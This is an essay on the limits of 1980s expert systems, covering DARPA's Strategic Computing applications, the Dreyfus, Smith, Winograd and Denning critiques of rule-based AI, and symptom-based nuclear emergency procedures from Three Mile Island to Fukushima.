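A real enemy also chooses its tactics, so a failure rate measured in peacetime exercises could be far too low for a war. An enemy who discovers that a radar cannot follow aircraft that split up will have its aircraft split up every time, whereas a rare combination of symptoms in medicine stays rare however badly a program handles it. In DARPA's own story, the other side owned the same radar and could look for its weaknesses in advance.

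The objection is strongest for missile defence and for judgments about what an enemy intends. It is weaker for some of what DARPA planned. Engineers could test a land vehicle by driving it over unfamiliar ground, which, unlike an enemy, would not adapt to defeat them. They could also test how a pilot's associate responded to faults in the aircraft.

### Replies from DARPA and other defenders

In 1983, DARPA's planners had argued that pilots in combat regularly had more information than they could handle, and that the military was already using computers with inflexible programs. They planned to build each application in stages and judge it by the methods the armed services used for other equipment. For example, they would compare pilots' performance with and without the Pilot's Associate, first in simulators and eventually on instrumented combat ranges. In two of the three applications, a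 person would still make the important decisions.

This is a reasonable reply to anyone who compares an expert system with a perfect adviser. A pilot without help may also miss a tactic or a fault, so a system that is only sometimes right could still improve the pilot's chances. The comparison would measure the system's effect on performance only in the situations on the range, so it couldn't show whether the system would mislead a pilot in other situations.

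McDermott and colleagues record that Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the 1984 panel, thought most people in government were level-headed about AI. In about three years at a Navy electronics command, he had looked at practically every project there involving computers, and all of them had run into trouble. The government kept buying such systems because some of them succeeded, and he expected the same pattern with AI. John McDermott added that human experts also make mistakes, and that customers who saw an expert system make one would learn more about its limits rather than reject the technology.

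Both men were responding to the worry about lost funding. Their argument works well for a company that can correct a faulty computer order, because the gains from a few successes can outweigh the losses from many failures. It works less well for nuclear defence, where one failure could do more harm than all the successes had done good.

In December 1985 the remaining members of the panel Parnas had left, known as the Eastport Group, replied to him more directly. They reported that the software for missile defence was feasible if the designers gave up tight central control. They proposed a loosely connected system whose parts could work largely on their own, so that engineers could test small parts and estimate how the whole would perform. This would reduce the damage from a fault in a single part. But if every part used the same rules, an unforeseen decoy could fool them all, and tests on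 a few parts would not reveal the weakness because nobody would have thought to include that decoy.

### What the three applications achieved

The land vehicle did best on roads. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, built an eight-wheeled vehicle that followed about a kilometre of test road at walking pace in 1985 and reached about 20 km/h by 1987. That year, researchers from Hughes drove it over short stretches of open country at about walking pace, using its sensors to avoid bushes and gullies. These results were notable for the time but fell far short of the planned 50 km journeys at up to 60 km/h. According to *ARPA and SCI*, slight differences in roads or scenery easily confused the programme's vehicles, and their computers could process only small monochrome images in real time. The main obstacle was therefore vision, which the navigation rules depended on.

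Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each led a team that developed a pilot's associate. By the early 1990s they had shown prototypes working with pilots in flight simulators. Neither prototype flew in a combat aircraft, so DARPA never made the comparison it had planned on combat ranges. In the simulators, the parts worked together quickly enough to be useful, but the simulators' designers had chosen every situation in advance.

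The clearest result in naval battle management came from FRESH, a system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii that tracked the readiness of ships. When a ship became unavailable, FRESH suggested replacements and showed how each choice would affect other plans, which saved the staff a great deal of time. A ship's breakdown might surprise the staff, but FRESH's builders had provided for that kind of event. Inferring what an enemy fleet intended, which the 1983 plan had promised, was much harder.

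Salisbury judges the programme's record on AI as mixed at best, but credits it with much greater success outside the three applications, in speech recognition and language understanding, which moved into military and commercial use. She concludes that, overall, the programme promised too much and delivered too little for more than $1 billion.

### Brittleness, money or changed priorities?

Budget cuts may have delayed or ended particular projects, but they do not explain why the larger expert systems failed to appear. Salisbury reports that DARPA lost $47.5 million after Congress ordered cuts at the end of 1985, and a law to balance the federal budget brought further reductions. But DARPA's spending on applied AI research still rose from $56 million in 1984 to $138 million in 1986, fell slightly in 1987, and reached $151 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council's *Funding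 a Revolution* (1999). Over the decade, the programme spent about the $1 billion that DARPA had originally committed.

According to *ARPA and SCI*, the faster hardware arrived but the expert systems "didn't scale", so slow computers don't fully explain the shortfall either. DARPA had hoped one general-purpose expert system would serve all three applications, and it paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop the tools. Four years into the programme, the agency was about to end both contracts, and the applications came to rely on software written for specific tasks. This is largely what Chandrasekaran had warned about in 1984.

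Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, had reached a similar view. Salisbury reports that Amarel doubted the goal of general AI systems from the start, because a system developed for one setting proved difficult to use in another. A vision system for driving, for instance, could not do the same job in a factory. McCarthy had described this brittleness, and it seems to be the main reason the general-purpose system failed.

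The National Research Council found that some contractors missed their milestones because of problems with the AI itself, and others because they had trouble fitting it into larger systems. By about 1990 DARPA had dropped the programme's AI goals and moved to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction. Salisbury attributes the decline to both limited funds and the lack of progress towards general AI, so disappointment with AI was partly responsible for the change in priorities.

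The critics' main prediction remained untested, because none of the three applications went into battle. However, *ARPA and SCI* reports that another product of the programme, a tool for planning military transport called DART, helped with logistics for the Gulf War of 1991 and saved more than the entire programme had cost. Victor Reis, a director of DARPA, claimed that DART had repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI within months. Reis had an obvious interest in saying so, but even a much smaller saving would have been a considerable success. DART helped its users move known quantities of people and equipment between known places, and it did not have to work out what the enemy would do.

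## What limits did critics claim, and how did builders answer?

In August 1985, while DARPA's contractors were working on their first prototypes, the main international AI conference, in Los Angeles, held a panel called *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?* Its chair, Terry Winograd of Stanford University, asked how reliable rule-based systems would be where their builders had not foreseen significant possibilities. Winograd was a critic of expert systems, as were Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and Brian Smith of Xerox, who had helped write the 1984 assessment of DARPA's plan. Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had worked on MYCIN, answered for the builders.

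The debate did not appear in print until 1989, when *AI Magazine* published a transcript in two parts. Davis's reply is in the second part (Vol. 10, No. 2). He argued that the same questions apply to human experts, that the technology was weak for the time being, and that rule-based systems would always fail occasionally, so people should use them with that in mind.

Nobody on the panel claimed that a set of rules could be complete. Other builders were just as frank. Bobrow and colleagues complained that the "flamboyant" terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had encouraged unrealistic expectations. Dhar (1985), in *On the Plausibility and Scope of Expert Systems in Management*, described existing knowledge bases as "extremely fragile". Adding knowledge often changed a system's behaviour in ways nobody had foreseen or wanted, so filling one gap could create another.

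Critics and builders disagreed about why rule sets were incomplete. If they were incomplete only because the technology was young, more work would improve them. Each critic gave a different reason to doubt this.

### Do experts follow rules?

Stuart Dreyfus developed his argument with his brother Hubert, a philosopher at Berkeley. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986) presents expertise as the last of five stages in learning a skill. The examples below come from a later version of that paper and from *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992).

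| Stage | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can recognise without experience | A student driver changes to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses features that people learn from examples and find hard to describe | The driver changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, which determines what matters and what to ignore | A chess player decides to attack the king and ignores the weaknesses this creates in her own position |
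| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, but still works out what to do | A driver feels that he is taking a wet bend too fast, then decides how to slow down |
| Expert | Sees at once what to do | The right move simply occurs to a chess master |

According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, rules start to become inadequate at the third stage. By then the learner meets so many situations, differing in so many small ways, that no one could list what to do in each.

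Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's argument against expert systems assumes that experts recognise a situation as a whole and respond without applying rules, and that a knowledge engineer can give a program only rules. They conclude that the program will lack whatever makes the specialist an expert, so it may do better than a beginner but will not match the specialists who supplied its rules.

Edward Feigenbaum's experience of interviewing specialists offers some support. When he suggested the rules they seemed to be using, they agreed but added that after enough patients or chip designs "you see that it isn't true after all". At that point, he wrote, knowledge threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". The brothers compare this with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks a religious expert for his rule for recognising piety and gets only examples.

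Feigenbaum had a different explanation. People learning to tie their shoes have to think about each step, whereas adults do it without thinking. He believed that adults still had the knowledge in a "compiled" form, like a program translated into machine code. If so, a patient knowledge engineer might still recover the rules. Specialists would struggle to state their rules under either explanation, so their difficulty in interviews doesn't show which one is right.

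Studies of how people solve physics problems came closer to testing the brothers' account of expertise. As Dhar summarises them, experts seem to know many patterns, which help them pick out the important features of a problem. Unless the problem is exceptionally difficult, they often work forward from general principles to the solution without trial and error. This fits the brothers' account of how experts assess a situation, but not their claim that rules and principles play no part in what experts do next.

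Herbert Simon, one of the founders of rule-based AI, also moved away from rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that he came to attribute expertise to tens of thousands of remembered experiences. They reject this account too, partly because nobody knows how an expert would measure the similarity between two cases or combine cases that point to different actions. But if Simon was right, a computer could store those cases too, and the argument against rules would not apply to programs in general.

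A program's performance is easier to test than an expert's thinking. MYCIN is a difficult case for the Dreyfus brothers because outside specialists rated its prescriptions for meningitis at least as highly as those of any Stanford specialist. In 1992 the brothers limited their claim to fields where people can verify the quality of performance. That limit might exclude MYCIN's score, which depended on the judges' opinions. But without a better measure, nobody could show that the specialists outperformed MYCIN either.

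The brothers preferred the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program. It once beat a state champion, who then won six games against it by mail. After 35 years of work, Samuel said the program could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest.

Chess, the critics' favourite example, later provided evidence against the broader form of their claim. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It relied mainly on searching about 200 million positions a second, so the match did not refute the narrower claim about programs that follow specialists' rules of thumb. But it showed that a machine can beat an expert without working as experts do, so facts about human skill alone cannot establish a limit for machines. The match proves little about unforeseen events, because chess has a fixed set of pieces that the programmers knew in advance.

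The brothers hold that intuition comes from experience of similar situations. In the 1992 paper they accept that people facing an entirely novel situation in a field they know go back to deliberate problem-solving, which a theory of the field can at least roughly describe. For example, a specialist who saw the first patient infected by fungus from the California windstorm would have had no experience of such cases, and would have had to reason about how the fungus travels.

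Nobody had given MYCIN that kind of knowledge, but builders might add it to a later system. Davis's point that the technology was weak for now is therefore strongest for the cases Winograd had asked about. The brothers could reply that it takes intuition to notice that a case is odd, since a doctor who didn't notice would never start to reason about the wind.

### A proof covers the model, not the world

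Smith's argument does not depend on how experts think. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, was writing for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war in Budapest that summer. He asked whether program verification, a mathematical technique for proving that programs are correct, could have prevented the false alarm at Thule, where the radar had picked up the moon. His answer was no, for reasons that apply equally to expert systems:

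1. A program works with a model of the world, and a model has to leave out almost everything to be of any use.
2. The program's actions take place in the world itself, where the things left out can matter.
3. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification, which describes the task in terms of the same model.

It follows that the proof cannot show whether the model leaves out something important.

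Smith's everyday examples come from traffic lights. Some lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal, and a bicycle may contain too little to trigger a change. He also once saw the cross-traffic get a green light while a slow tractor was only halfway across the junction. In both cases the lights worked as designed, but the designers had pictured traffic as cars.

He also shows how a program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do what the programmer wanted. Suppose a programmer wants to split a number C into two factors, specifies that the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C, and proves that it does. For 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification. The programmer adds that neither number may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14.

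More care would have prevented that mistake. The moon is a harder case, because somebody would have had to think of it before writing the program or the specification. A proof that the program met its specification would have missed the problem, because both left out the moon. The program that checked ONCOCIN's cancer rules had the same limit.

Simulations have the same problem, because people build them from models too. Smith mentions an operator who loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack onto a computer that then happened to take over from the main machine. For some tense moments, people mistook the simulated attack for a real one. A model of incoming missiles would probably not have accounted for this kind of mix-up.

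Smith's logic is hard to fault, but others have objected to how much he concluded from it. Ladkin, a specialist in computer safety, calls his conclusion about verification "drastic". Hähnle's *Program and Code* distinguishes the program, a mathematical object with an exact meaning, from the code that runs on a machine. It uses this distinction to reject a well-known claim that verification is impossible. Smith's claim was more modest than that one. He thought proofs were useful because writing one forces programmers to spell out their assumptions, but he wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

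Smith also claimed that systems commonly fail because of what their models leave out, which accident investigations can test. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson later wrote, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Requirements are statements of what a system should do, so the fault she describes arises before anyone writes the program. Her view supports Smith's claim, but it is a specialist's judgement, not a count of accidents.

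Smith and Davis largely agreed about human experts. Smith wrote that people also think in terms of partial models and that the same limits apply to them. He did not want a person to replace the computer in deciding within seconds whether to launch missiles, because no kind of reasoning could deal adequately with the situation in that time. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

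Smith did see a difference in what people expect of each other. A soldier who follows an order to murder civilians is guilty of a crime, because armies expect soldiers to interpret their instructions and sometimes to refuse them. People rely on judgement to cover the cases that instructions miss. Smith thought the AI of 1985 was about as far from such judgement "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon", though he did not argue that a computer could never have it.

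He also thought that some tasks were easier to model than others. He borrowed Winograd's term "systematic domains" for fields in which people can clearly define the relevant objects and properties in advance. His examples were bacterial infections of the blood (MYCIN's first subject), warehouse stocks and, to some extent, the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. Tasks that involve human intentions, such as negotiation and teaching, were among the worst choices for an expert system.

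In such fields Davis's advice to use the systems with their failures in mind seems reasonable. Smith also pointed out that people usually accept a program because it has worked fairly reliably in use, and that they expect some failures. But a user who knows how often a program fails still doesn't know which answers are wrong. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 20 of 1,000 cases, with no visible sign of error. A doctor who rechecks 100 cases at random will find two of the mistakes on average. To be sure of finding all 20, the doctor would have to recheck every case, and the program would save little work.

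The comparison with human experts also leaves out the value of a second opinion. The specialists in MYCIN's blinded test often disagreed, so an unsure doctor could learn something by asking another doctor. Asking the same program again would produce the same answer, and every hospital that used it would share its gaps.

### Restating the problem

Around 1970 Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program of the kind he later criticised, which obeyed typed English commands by moving blocks in a simulated world. He later abandoned AI, and in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, tried to explain why such programs were so rigid. Peter Denning, a computer scientist at a NASA research institute, took up their argument in his *American Scientist* column, published as the report *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems* (1988).

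As Denning explains, Winograd and Flores drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that skilled people mostly act without conscious thought. They begin to think about what they are doing when something interrupts them. Winograd and Flores call this interruption a breakdown. A carpenter, for example, pays no attention to the hammer until its head comes loose.

They argue that builders must decide, before writing any rules, which objects and properties the rules can mention, and that this choice blinds the builders to everything else. They also argue that when a description breaks down, a person can drop it and restate the problem, whereas an expert system can work only within the context its builders gave it. They conclude that when a case calls for a new description, the program will carry on with the old one.

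Email shows how a description can hide something important. Designers built most email systems of the time around what an observer would see two colleagues exchange, a series of messages and acknowledgements. Winograd and Flores looked instead at what the colleagues had committed themselves to do, and saw requests, offers, promises and reports of completion. A system that records only messages cannot show which promises are still outstanding.

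The first premise is sound, as the two patients on either side of the windstorm showed. The second is weaker, because noticing a breakdown and restating the problem are separate abilities. DARPA's planners wanted their naval system to notice when events contradicted its predictions. Restating the problem is much harder, and none of the systems the panel had in mind could do it.

Davis's comparison with human experts needs qualifying. In July 1976 an unknown pneumonia broke out after an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Doctors had no name for Legionnaires' disease either, and researchers took about six months to identify the bacterium. But within days of the first deaths, health officials knew they were facing an illness they could not identify. MYCIN, which considered only one patient at a time, could not have reached that conclusion.

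Still, it took many doctors, officials and laboratories to work this out. One doctor seeing one patient that July might well have diagnosed ordinary pneumonia. Davis's point is a good one if the program is being compared with one doctor during one consultation. A fair comparison with the medical profession over several months would also include the people who maintain the program, who could add the disease once somebody else had discovered it.

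Winograd himself compared expert systems to a bureaucracy, which he thought was just as rigid and unable to adapt when circumstances change. The comparison partly supports Davis, because bureaucracies consist of people, and officials who may only apply the rules will also mishandle a case that the rules did not anticipate. Unlike an expert system, however, an official can usually see that the result is absurd and refer the case to somebody with the authority to make an exception.

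Some builders were already leaving this part of the work to people. Dhar was developing PLANET, a planning system for managers at a large computer manufacturer. In this kind of planning, no single expert has all the knowledge, and new information can force managers to rebuild part or all of their plan. PLANET therefore recorded the assumptions and alternatives behind each part of a plan, so that managers could see what to reconsider when circumstances changed. This fits Winograd and Flores's advice that designers try to anticipate breakdowns, and Denning's view that systems which organise information for human experts to interpret were more likely to succeed where expert systems had failed.

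### Denning's unknown unknowns

Denning also divided phenomena into the known, the "known unknown" and the "unknown unknown". A known unknown is something a person does not know but knows how to find out, such as the result of a test nobody has run yet. An unknown unknown is something the person does not know is missing and has no language to discuss. He argued that because a program is an expression in language, designers cannot specify procedures for their own unknown unknowns.

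His example is a diagnostic program written before anyone understood the immune system. It would miss everything connected with immunity, including immune diseases. Unlike the program, medical researchers could eventually recognise the gap and explain it.

The conclusion holds for procedures that name the case, but not for all procedures. A designer who has never heard of cholera can write a rule to replace fluid in any patient who is losing too much of it. That rule would have helped McCarthy's cholera patient, for whom MYCIN recommended only an antibiotic, because it responds to the fluid loss rather than the disease. The rule would still need a term for fluid loss, and it would not help with an illness that kills in a way the designer had not considered.

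Denning also considered the suggestion that a program could discover its own blind spots and add rules to remove them. He replied that this assumes rules can describe human creativity, which was the question in dispute. His objection is fair against anyone who treats the assumption as established, but it does not show that the assumption is false. Denning asked his opponents only to treat it as a hypothesis.

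Denning preferred systems that learn. He imagined a designer building a robot to hit home runs at baseball. The designer would naturally install sensors, fast motors and a powerful computer to calculate the paths of ball and bat. Professional players describe hitting a home run differently, saying things like "the ball was just hanging in the air". Nobody could turn that into a rule, but it gave Denning the idea of a robot that swings at pitched balls, watches the results and gradually builds up experience.

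He pointed to speech recognition, where systems that learned from recorded patterns were making progress after attempts to write rules had failed. Learned systems went on to dominate the field. However, speech systems have plenty of recordings to learn from and a robot can practise on thousands of pitches, whereas no such practice is available for a nuclear attack or a new disease.

### Current rules, all rules or any formal representation?

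The critics did not agree with each other about how far the limit extended, and the possible positions lead to different predictions.

| Where the limit lies | Who argued for it | What to expect in unanticipated cases |
|---|---|---|
| In the technology of the time | Davis | Failures become rarer as methods improve and knowledge bases grow, but never stop completely |
| In written rules | Dreyfus and Dreyfus | Systems that learn may do better in some isolated fields |
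| In any formal representation | Smith and Winograd | Every system fails on some cases, whether people wrote its rules or it learned from data |

Denning belongs in two rows of this table. His argument about the unknown unknown applies to any program, because people write all programs in some language. Yet he expected learning systems to succeed where rules had failed. The two views are compatible if experience can teach a system to respond to things its designer could not describe, though the designer still has to choose what its sensors measure.

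Davis's position is the easiest to test. Researchers could record how often a system fails as its builders improve it, as long as they used cases the builders had not seen. To test the claim about written rules, they could give a rule-based system and a learned one the same unfamiliar cases. The claim about all formal representations is safer and less informative. A single new kind of failure supports it, and no number of successes can refute it. Nor can anyone use it to estimate how often a system will fail, which people need to know when deciding whether to use one.

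The opposite position had a similar weakness. In their physical symbol system hypothesis, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon claimed that any machine or brain that produces behaviour by manipulating symbols "can be organised to exhibit general intelligence" if it is large enough (quoted in Dreyfus, 1991). If one set of rules fails, a supporter can always answer that its builders had not yet organised it properly or made it large enough.

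Denning reports a more direct argument for the same side. The brain's parts obey the laws of physics and chemistry, so with enough information a computer could in principle calculate what a person will do next. If this is correct, some program could deal with surprises as well as a person does. But that program would simulate a brain, and even the argument's supporters, as Denning presents them, allowed perhaps a hundred years to gain the necessary knowledge and computing power. The argument is no reason to expect a few thousand if-then rules collected from interviews to do as well.

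In their 1992 paper, the Dreyfus brothers also discussed neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. They saw no obvious theoretical reason why a network should not become an expert at an isolated task such as chess, but they were much less hopeful about general intelligence. Their view of chess proved correct in 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a level far above any human player by playing against itself.

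The brothers' main doubt concerned new cases. A network has so many adjustable connections that even tens of thousands of training examples do not determine them all. Two networks can therefore give the same answers on every training example and quite different answers on the next case. The brothers illustrate this with what they call a legend about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on the original photographs but failed on new ones. All the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

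Whether or not this happened, a system can fail this way without written rules. The brothers also note that a network's designer has to choose which features represent a situation, just as a rule's author does. On this point they were closer to Winograd than their criticism of rules suggests.

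## Can rules be written for emergencies that nobody foresaw?

A rule can help in an emergency its author never imagined if it responds to the danger regardless of the cause. For example, a rule about replacing lost fluid would have helped McCarthy's cholera patient. The nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures on this principle after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators follow the procedures step by step, so they work like a set of rules with people as the inference engine. At about the same time, engineers in Idaho began to build the principle into an expert system.

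### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps circulate water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The water carries heat to steam generators. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure high enough that the rest of the water does not boil. The core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling.

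Before 1979, nuclear plant operators had a separate procedure for each type of accident, so they had to work out what had happened before they could pick the right one. According to *Guidelines for preparing emergency procedures for nuclear power plants*, these procedures did not address less serious but more likely emergencies, and the action plan drawn up after Three Mile Island called for new ones that did.

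Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators assumed the valve had closed.

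The pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose, because water elsewhere in the system had begun to boil and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. The operators had learned to expect both to fall in a leak, so the rising level seemed to mean that there was too much water. They had been trained never to fill the pressurizer completely, because they would lose control of the pressure, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. About half the core melted, although the containment, the strong building around the reactor, kept in most of the radioactive material.

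A rule-based program with the same knowledge would probably have made the same mistake. A rule for detecting leaks that required both pressure and level to fall would not have matched, but a rule for cutting back the pumps when the level was high would have. A similar valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, but nobody had turned that experience into a procedure for the operators at Three Mile Island.

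### Watching the danger instead of the cause

In 1982, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued guidelines (NUREG-0899) for emergency procedures that would let operators keep a plant safe without first diagnosing the accident. The resulting symptom-based procedures direct operators to watch a few safety functions, the things a plant must keep doing to protect the core and contain radioactive material.

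Owners of reactors built by the American company Westinghouse adopted guidelines with six functions, in order of priority.

| Safety function | What the crew checks | How the crew might restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the nuclear reaction shut down | Reactor power | Insert control rods or add boron, which absorbs neutrons |
| Cool the core | Temperature above the core, and how close the water is to boiling | Inject water |
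| Carry the heat away | Water level and flow in the steam generators | Find another supply of water for them |
| Protect the reactor vessel from cracking | Pressure and the rate of cooling | Slow the cooling or lower the pressure |
| Protect the containment | Pressure, water and radiation inside it | Spray water to condense steam |
| Keep the right amount of water in the reactor system | Level in the pressurizer | Add or remove water |

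In practice, the method works as follows:

1. The crew confirms that the reactor has shut down and that the automatic safety systems have started.
2. One member of the crew keeps checking the six functions against set limits, while the others continue with the current procedure.
3. If a reading shows a serious threat to a function, the crew switches to the procedure for restoring it. If several functions are under serious threat, the severity of each threat and the order in the table determine which comes first.
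4. That procedure lists several ways to restore the function. If one fails, the crew tries the next.
5. Once the function is back within its limits, the crew returns to the earlier procedure and keeps checking.

About six minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, the water was at roughly 305 °C. Water that hot boils when the pressure drops below about 92 atmospheres, and the pressure had fallen to about that level. A crew using the new method would have compared the temperature and pressure, found that the core was losing its cooling, and kept the emergency pumps running despite the high level in the pressurizer. They could have done this without knowing about the valve. They would still have had to find it to stop the leak, but the core would have had water in the meantime.

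The industry still relied partly on diagnosis. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, describe a two-track system at the Point Lepreau plant in Canada. Operators use a specific procedure if they recognise the cause and there is a procedure for it. The second track applies when critical safety measurements go outside their limits.

Knowing the cause still matters because different accidents can look alike. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* concludes that the new approach could in theory produce effective guidelines, but raises a concern about operators concentrating on a few functions when different accidents share features. For example, a broken steam pipe cools the reactor quickly, which makes its water contract. Pressure and water level then fall much as they do in a leak, but the crew needs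 to stop the excessive cooling.

### An expert system with a fallback

*REACTOR* (Nelson, 1982) describes an expert system that EG&G Idaho was developing to help operators diagnose and treat reactor accidents. Nelson compared the operators to doctors, who have little to do while the patient is well but must diagnose and treat an emergency quickly.

REACTOR's rules for known accidents compared the plant's readings with the pattern expected in each one. For instance, falling pressure in the reactor and rising pressure in the containment would suggest a leak inside the containment. If no known accident matched, the program could instead identify which safety function was threatened and look for a way to restore it.

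For this second task Nelson introduced the response tree, a diagram of the ways in which a plant's equipment can perform a function. Suppose a plant can inject water with any of three pumps, from either of two tanks, through either of two pipes. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 routes. Each of the seven parts may work or fail, so there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of working and broken parts. The program does not need a rule for each combination, because it can go through the 12 routes in order of preference and recommend the first that still works, whether a fire, a flood or an electrician's mistake disabled the others.

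A route needs a working pump, tank and pipe, so at least one route remains in 63 of the 128 combinations of working and failed parts: (2³ − 1) × (2² − 1) × (2² − 1) = 63. If each part failed in 10% of accidents, independently of the others, a route would remain in about 98% of accidents. But if all three pumps used the same electricity supply, losing that supply would block all 12 routes.

When Nelson published his paper, REACTOR was still under development and had not yet been validated. The researchers tested response trees separately, as an aid for operators. *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* describes a prototype that assessed a simulated reactor after an accident and recommended corrective actions. In a 1983 experiment reported in *Response tree evaluation*, 28 reactor operators had to set up a piping system to inject coolant and stop a simulated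 reactor from overheating. Operators did no better with the aid than without it. A trial of this size could miss a small benefit, but the result gave the NRC little reason to expect a large one.

Another report, *Response tree evaluation*, describes the researchers' second experiment, which tested an automated version with trained reactor operators. Both experiments evaluated response trees, so they could not show whether REACTOR would recognise an accident that its other rules did not cover.

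REACTOR's design had a weak point, because the program turned to its fallback only when its rules for known accidents found no match. If those rules had matched the wrong accident, it would not have used the fallback. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they thought the problem was too much water. Westinghouse's method reduces this risk because someone keeps checking the safety functions even when the crew is confident of its diagnosis.

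### Where crews had to go beyond the procedures

By the early 1990s, American crews had years of experience with the new procedures. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined whether following the steps was enough. They filmed up to 11 crews at each of two plants on training simulators. Some were regular shift crews, and others were made up of administrative staff who held operating licences. Most crews had four or five members. Each plant ran its own version of two emergencies, which gave 38 runs to analyse.

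| Emergency | What the procedures did not settle | What most crews did |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor water leaks into a low-pressure cooling system and bursts a pipe outside the containment | One step required crews to find and isolate the leak but did not explain how | Found one explanation for all the symptoms |
| The same leak, but the water breaks through into another cooling system | Crews could not always reach the relevant procedure by following the steps | Looked for the sources of both leaks and tried to isolate them |
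| The steam generators lose their water supply, and a relief valve leaks | There was no guidance on the valve and only a vague caution about starting emergency injection manually | Identified the leak, but waited for a clearer instruction before starting injection |
| The same failures, but the crew restores the water supply | The crew had to return to a procedure whose steps could cut off the supply again | Recognised that some of the steps no longer applied |

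The leak in the first emergency was hard to recognise because its early symptoms suggested the wrong location. A valve in the low-pressure system released radioactive water into a tank inside the containment, and the tank burst. The radiation alarms there suggested an ordinary leak inside the containment, so the crews followed the procedure for that while pressure built up in a pipe in the neighbouring building.

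Five of the 11 crews noticed an early alarm from the low-pressure system, and four of them identified the problem from that alarm or the system's pressure reading. Of the six that missed it, four learned of the problem only after a phone call from an instructor playing a worker in the other building. By the end, eight crews had a plausible explanation that connected all the symptoms. Two thought there were two separate leaks, and one knew only that something was wrong with the low-pressure system.

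One crew succeeded without having noticed the alarm or received the clue about the building. They first suspected a leak in the seals on the main pumps, but the pressure kept falling after they closed the valves that would have stopped such a leak. They then went through a printout of past alarms and found the one they had missed. Using drawings of the pipes, they worked out that water could be flowing backwards through a series of leaking valves. The crew's emergency procedure did not spell out this reasoning, though programs for model-based diagnosis attempt something similar.

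An earlier step in the same procedure required crews to check whether pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing", and to go back to step 1 if it was falling. It was falling for six crews, but five of them treated it as stable and went on. They knew that the step was meant to detect a broken steam generator, and that their own efforts to cool the plant explained the fall. A program that checked only the readings would have sent them back to step 1. But the crews' training covered this exception, so a knowledge engineer could have written it into a program.

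In the third and fourth emergencies, the relief valve was shown as closed while it was leaking, much as at Three Mile Island. Most crews worked out that there was a leak without help from the procedures. But in the fourth, two crews with a leaking valve initially attributed the symptoms to cooling and decided against emergency injection.

In every emergency, at least one crew, or about 10%, had difficulty finding the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues chose demanding cases, so this is not an estimate of how often crews would fail in real accidents. The study also could not measure how much the procedures helped, because every crew had them. But it provides good evidence that crews could not handle these emergencies properly by following the steps alone. Roth and colleagues conclude that the procedures greatly reduced the need for operators to diagnose accidents and plan a response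 on the spot, but did not remove it.

An earlier study compared human crews with a program called the Cognitive Environment Simulation, which the NRC had funded to model how operators think. Both used the same evidence and similar reasoning to identify the kind of leak in the first two emergencies. The program detected disturbances sooner and traced their consequences more thoroughly, partly because it did not have to follow the procedures at the same time. This counts against the idea that only a person can reason beyond a written procedure. But the study used only one crew of two instructors for each version of the leak, and it does not show how the program would handle a fault outside its knowledge of the plant.

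### What the procedures take for granted

Symptom-based procedures replace a long list of possible accidents with a short list of functions. Engineers can list most of the ways to get water to a core, even though nobody could list every cause of a leak. The approach still requires instruments the crew can trust, enough working equipment to restore a function, and a list that includes every function that matters.

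The NRC recognised the importance of instruments from the start. In a letter to reactor owners, the NRC (1982) dealt with the new procedures together with displays of key safety measurements, reviews of control room design, and instruments for following an accident. Procedures based on the state of the plant can also be limited in scope. Those described by EDF Energy cover the accidents addressed in the safety case (the documents that justify the plant's safety), while severe accidents are a separate category.

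On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, but their cores still needed cooling. The tsunami that followed flooded the plant's emergency generators and much of its electrical equipment. The plant's symptom-based procedures relied on the control rooms having power for their instruments. At Units 1 and 2 the batteries failed as well, and the operators lost most of their readings.

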